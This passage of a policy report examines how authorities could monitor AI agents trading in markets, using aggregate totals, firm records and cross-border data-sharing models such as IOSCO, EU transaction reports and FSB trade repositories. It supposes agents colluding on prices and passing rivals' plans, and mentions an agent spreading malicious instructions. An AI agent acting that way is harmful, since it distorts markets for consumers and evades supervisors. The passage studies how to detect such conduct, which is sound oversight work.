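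Correlation turned out to be a poor warning of a crash, however. Kohli created 240 simulated economies with different settings, measured each one for two and a half years and tried to forecast the worst falls in the next two and a half. The correlation between agents' trades explained about 1% of the differences between economies. An index that used the size of their trading explained 56%. Its main part is:

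price impact × market volatility × √(variability of the agents' total net trading)

Price impact is how far a given amount of trading moves prices. The index probably works better than correlation alone, because agents can be closely correlated and still trade too little to matter. A supervisor who watched only correlation could easily miss the danger. The index also needs only totals and public prices, so the privacy method still works.

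All of this comes from Kohli's simulation, in which agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. Nobody yet has large-scale data on how real agents trade. The privacy results also assume that the platforms run the aggregation correctly and don't conspire with whoever collects the totals.

### What totals cannot show

A total across firms is designed to hide each firm's contribution, so it can't identify the firm responsible. It also can't show who acted first, what an agent was responding to or whether a firm ignored a warning. An authority therefore needs the original records to fine a firm.

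An authority that sees only totals can also miss a small group of agents acting together. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 agents that act independently, except for twelve that always move together. If each agent's variance is 1, those twelve raise the variance of the total by about 13%, from 1,000 to 1,132. The authority wouldn't notice this increase in three weeks of daily totals, because its estimate of the variance would have a chance error of about 31%.

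A separate total for those twelve would rise from 12 to 144, which would be easy to notice. But the authority would have to know which twelve to group together, and small groups are difficult to keep private. If eleven of the firms shared their figures with each other, they could subtract them from the total and learn the twelfth's. Adding enough noise to the total to prevent this might also hide the rise.

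A firm can also lie about its contribution, and the random numbers would hide the lie. The authority would occasionally need to compare a few firms' reports with their original records.

### Early warning and investigation

Shared totals suit early warning because an authority can compute them every day for a whole market without reading anyone's records. Records kept by firms suit investigation because the authority can request exactly what it needs once it has a reason to look. A central database can do both and is the best of the three at finding unexpected patterns in old data. Such a database is easier to justify for stock orders, which are standardized and reveal little about a person's life, than for agents' conversations.

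For the twelve retailers, an authority could use totals first and ask for more only as the evidence grew:

1. After a week, the kettle's price has risen from $40 to $42.27. The authority asks for the total of the retailers' wholesale costs, which has gone from $300 to $312. Costs have risen by $1 a kettle, which explains less than half of the increase.
2. An official outside the team approves a query to all twelve retailers for their price changes, the rival prices their agents acted on and the model versions. The query doesn't ask for instructions or messages.
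3. The replies show that Retailer A usually raises its price first and the others follow. An independent official approves a request for A's instructions to its agent, and A has two days to object.
4. The instructions turn out to say only that the agent should maximize profit and obey the marketplace's rules. If the authority drops the case, it deletes the replies and keeps a log of who read them.

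## Watching agents that act across borders

An authority can usually demand records only from firms that are in its country or do business there. But a single deal between AI agents can leave records in four countries, and no single authority can demand them all. Financial regulators have tried three approaches to this problem, with very different results.

### One deal, four countries

Suppose Retailer A is a German company. Its purchasing agent runs on a model from provider X, an American company that hosts the model on servers in Canada. The agent buys kettles from the agent of a manufacturer in Malaysia. Germany's competition authority suspects that the manufacturer's agent is telling each retailer's agent what the other retailers plan to charge.

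| Record | Who holds it | Who could order its release |
|---|---|---|
| A's instructions and its agent's messages | Retailer A, in Germany | The German authority |
| What A's agent asked the model | Provider X, in the United States | A US authority |
| What the manufacturer's agent told other retailers | The manufacturer, in Malaysia | Malaysia's competition authority |
| Data on the servers | The data center's owner, in Canada | A Canadian court, though the owner may be unable to read the data |

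A's log would contain both sides of its conversation with the manufacturer. It wouldn't show whether the manufacturer's agent then passed A's plans to a rival, and the case depends on that. If the rival is French, the German authority can turn to its French counterpart, because EU law lets national competition authorities exchange evidence, but Malaysia's authority could decline to help.

The location of the servers probably matters least. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give US investigators emails it stored in Dublin, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which lets US criminal investigators demand data an American service provider controls, wherever the provider keeps it. The German authority itself couldn't use that law.

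### Automatic exchange within the EU

The EU's securities regulators avoid many such requests by exchanging records automatically. An investment firm generally reports its trades to one national authority, in a format common to all member states. If the main market for the stock is in another member state, that authority forwards the report to its counterpart there. For example, when a Spanish broker trades shares in a German carmaker, Germany's regulator gets the record without asking for it.

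Kaizen, a company that checks firms' reports, says national regulators run automated alerts and combine data from several reporting regimes to find possible market abuse. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, coordinates these regulators. Its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) puts the volume of this data at about 9.2 billion trades in 2025.

An American firm that trades on a Paris exchange may have no duty to report to an EU authority, so the exchange reports the firm's trades. FESE, which represents European exchanges, calls this arrangement stable. An online marketplace could likewise send an authority the records of foreign deployers' agents, even if the deployers had no office in that authority's country.

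Authorities also pass on warnings about particular trades. ESMA's *Report on Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports* (2025) covers notifications that national authorities exchanged with one another and with regulators outside the European Economic Area.

Under this system, firms may have to report overlapping information under three sets of rules, and in June 2025 ESMA asked for views on letting them "report once". The system also depends on shared law. Britain lost access to the information exchange when its post-Brexit transition ended on December 31, 2020, although traders in London continued to deal in many of the same stocks.

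### Requests for evidence under the IOSCO memorandum

Most countries have no shared legislature to set up an automatic exchange, so their securities regulators use a memorandum that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) introduced in 2002. A regulator investigating a possible offense describes the case and asks a foreign regulator for bank records, brokerage records or a witness statement. The foreign regulator then uses its own powers to get this evidence. It can't refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country, but it can refuse on grounds of national interest.

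IOSCO counted 130 signatories to the memorandum at the end of 2024. Its *2026 Work Program* (2026) lists 131, and Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that Belize joined in May. Without the memorandum, 131 regulators would need 8,515 separate agreements, one for each pair.

Regulators now routinely use the IOSCO MMoU to exchange information. They did so 56 times in 2003 and 5,532 times in 2021, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*, and IOSCO reports 6,359 exchanges in 2024. That is about one a week for each signatory, which is enough for investigations but far too few to monitor a market with billions of trades.

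A regulator also has to suspect something before it can ask. In a review of 34 jurisdictions, IOSCO found that many regulators could not map their own cross-border surveillance capabilities, so they may not know which foreign activity they are missing.

A 2017 enhanced version of the memorandum covers evidence that would be useful in cases about agents. *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, lists telephone and internet records, compelled interviews and guidance on freezing assets. Malaysia signed the enhanced version in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* (2025). The enhanced version would not help the German authority, because it is for securities cases and the agents are trading kettles.

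### Why regulators could not combine derivatives data

Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives are contracts that firms make directly with each other, often to protect themselves against changes in interest or exchange rates. After OTC derivatives helped spread the 2008 financial crisis, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed in 2009 that firms should report all of these contracts to databases called trade repositories.

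Countries then wrote their own reporting rules before agreeing on common formats or who could see the data. By September 2014, 25 trade repositories were operating or announced in 11 jurisdictions, according to Finextra's *FSB report explores aggregation of OTC trade repository data*.

Suppose a London bank and a New York bank agree on a $100 million contract, and each reports it in its own country. An analyst who adds the two countries' databases together will count $200 million unless the two reports share a trade number.

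The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and the EU, reviewed the trade-reporting system in 2015. The system was a success by one measure, since the FSB (2015) reported that 19 of 24 jurisdictions had rules covering more than 90% of transactions in their markets. But the *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) found only a few cases in which a foreign authority had direct access to a repository, and no working example of a foreign authority getting data through the local regulator.

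Some of the obstacles were technical. Firms could write dates in different ways, and many reports lacked common codes for the trade, the product or the company. Others were legal:

- **United States:** An outside authority that wanted direct access had to promise to cover certain legal costs for the repository and its US regulator. Canadian firms reported to repositories in the United States, so even the Bank of Canada faced this condition when it wanted direct access to Canadian data.
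- **European Union:** A country with its own repositories needed an international agreement with the EU. Some US authorities said they might have no power to sign one, because US law would treat it as a treaty.
- **India:** Only the central bank could see the data, so the country's own securities regulator could not.

Privacy and secrecy laws also led some firms to leave out the name of the other party. An authority might then see that five banks were each owed $200 million without learning that one fund owed all of it.

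Governments later fixed much of this. Congress repealed the US condition in December 2015, and in 2019 the EU allowed a European Commission decision to replace the international agreement. The 2015 review had flagged 16 jurisdictions for possible barriers, conditions or unclear rules on reporting under foreign requirements, according to a follow-up by the FSB. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) listed twelve jurisdictions that had widened authorities' access or were doing so. Barriers to full reporting, or doubts about them, remained only in China, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

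Old records were harder to repair. Firms had hidden names in a small share of trades, typically 5% or less. Most of the jurisdictions that gave a view told the FSB that restoring those names would be difficult or even illegal. Some customers had no reason to agree to be named in the record of a trade they had already made.

Common product codes became compulsory in the United States and the EU only in 2024, 15 years after the G20 agreement. ESMA says data quality has improved significantly since the EU's 2024 changes, which included these codes. But Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO proposes good practices concerning OTC commodities derivatives markets* (2026) describes persistent trouble obtaining and combining data on commodity contracts. Five associations, including the derivatives trade group FIA (2026), want regulators to make better use of the data they already have before asking for more.

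### What to settle before collection begins

The EU's transaction reports suggest a better order, because the same law set both the format and the duty to forward them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the EU could impose that law on all its members and the G20 could not. But countries could still settle several things before they require records of agents' interactions:

1. Agree on agent identifiers, each tied to the deployer's legal entity identifier.
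2. Agree on the few fields that every record needs, such as the time, the event number and the other party.
3. Change any law that would stop a foreign authority from receiving those fields, and say what it may use them for.
4. Exchange trial records to find out whether they join up.
5. Start compulsory reporting.

Firms should also put permission to share records into their contracts from the start. The FSB recommended such standing consent for derivatives, and banks find it much easier to get from new customers than from those who have stopped trading.

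Waiting for a perfect standard would be a mistake too. Regulators were already using the flawed derivatives data for some purposes in 2015, and they would have had no data if they had waited for the product codes. A law could set a start date, require only the basic fields at first, and add the description of each task or product later.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU mainly when they put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or when they provide or deploy AI systems whose output people use in the EU. The Malaysian manufacturer's agent sends its offers to Germany, so the Act might well apply to the manufacturer.

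That would not help the German authority much, because the Act imposes few requirements on an ordinary purchasing agent. A manufacturer with no property in the EU might also ignore a fine. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep certain documents and produce them on request. A monitoring mandate could require the same of large foreign deployers.

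### When obeying one country breaks another's law

An order for records can leave a firm with no lawful choice if another country's law forbids handing them over. Under EU data-protection law, a firm can't send personal data abroad just because a foreign authority orders it to. It needs an international agreement or another legal ground for the transfer. China's Data Security Law requires organizations to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies.

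Routine reports may cause fewer legal conflicts than requests for evidence. France restricts gathering evidence for foreign proceedings, but it told the Financial Stability Board that this law did not apply to regular reports under a foreign reporting regime. If the same reasoning held for agents, a French retailer could file daily records abroad more easily than it could answer a single request for evidence from a foreign investigator.

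The safest route is usually for one authority to ask another for help. The German authority would ask Malaysia's to collect the manufacturer's messages under Malaysian law, so the manufacturer would not have to obey a foreign order. But Malaysia would need a law that let its authority help foreign authorities.

### Firms that move

A deployer could move to a country with no monitoring mandate. Crypto companies have done something similar. Binance, a large exchange, left China in 2017, moved to Japan and later said it had no headquarters. The US could still prosecute it because it had American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Ordinary supervision is harder. IOSCO said in an October 2025 review that most major crypto companies operated globally, but regulators still made limited use of arrangements for sharing information across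 borders.

A mandate should therefore depend on where an agent does business. If Retailer A moved its headquarters but kept selling to Germans through a marketplace, the marketplace could still report what A's agent did. But if A sold only through its own website, Germany would have to rely on reports from A or A's new home country.

Countries can also put pressure on the places firms move to. In 2013 IOSCO voted to gradually reduce the influence of members that hadn't signed its memorandum, calling them "potential safe havens" for wrongdoers, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). The pressure seems to have helped, since only seven of its 129 ordinary members still hadn't signed it at the end of 2024.

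### Distrust between the United States and China

US and Chinese officials would each have reason to suspect that the other side wanted records of agents' activity for spying or commercial advantage.

The United States and China have shared sensitive records before, but only after a long dispute. US law requires regulators to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges. China blocked full inspections of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade, citing secrecy and sovereignty. In 2020 Congress threatened to bar companies from US trading if their auditors remained closed to inspection. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors got full access for the first time that year.

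The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors. A Chinese deployer whose agents never enter the US market would have no such reason to cooperate. The United States and China might start by exchanging warnings that reveal very little, such as the identifier of an agent that is spreading malicious instructions. Either country could act on such a warning without seeing the other's records.

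### What international forums have agreed

No international forum appears to have agreed to collect or exchange records of interactions among agents. In May 2026, IOSCO's board approved a set of AI tools for supervisors, but these are guidance for national regulators. The FSB opened a consultation on June 10 on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and encouraged their cyber experts to share more information. Breeden cites the FSB and G7 actions in arguing that countries shouldn't wait for a crisis before cooperating.

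The international network of AI institutes, which began work in November 2024 without China, has done more on agents themselves. In July 2025 it published a joint exercise that tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. The exercise compared ways of testing individual agents and did not examine what happens when different companies' agents interact.

According to a 2025 essay from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, no framework requires or even enables AI companies to test their agents together. The essay proposes neutral test environments, which the institutes' network, the UN's telecommunication agency or the Frontier Model Forum could help coordinate. These tests would not use customers' records, so countries could probably agree on them sooner than on monitoring.

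### A global body or linked national watchers

A global body with its own database would have the widest view. It could see the Malaysian manufacturer's agent dealing with retailers in ten countries, while each national authority would see only the dealings with retailers in its own country. But governments would have to agree on a treaty, pay for the body and trust it with their companies' secrets. The FSB avoids most of these problems because its decisions aren't binding, but for the same reason it can't force a country to hand over anything.

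*Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (Lovegrove, 2014) describes three options that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) compared for combining derivatives data. The first was one central database. The second, a middle course, was a "logically centralised" system, in which the records stay where they are and a central service finds and joins them. The third left each authority to combine the raw data itself. The FSB strongly preferred either of the first two to the third.

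For agents, the middle option could begin as a small shared index. Each national authority would keep its own records and list in the index which companies' agents appear in them and when. The German authority would enter the manufacturer's code, learn that France and Spain also had records of its agent, and ask them for the relevant messages. The index would need strict access rules.

Linked authorities would still miss many interactions. If the countries that joined were home to 80% of agents, and agents met at random, the authorities would hold records from both sides of only 64% of interactions. Requests also take time, and provider X might delete its records while officials in two countries exchanged letters. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, offers a partial answer to this delay. Its members must keep a contact point open day and night, and one country can ask another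 to preserve data at once while it prepares a formal request.

Linked national authorities seem the better choice for now, mainly because a few countries could start without waiting for the rest. France and Germany could connect their records next year and let Malaysia join when its law allowed. A global body without the United States or China would have little advantage over linked national authorities.
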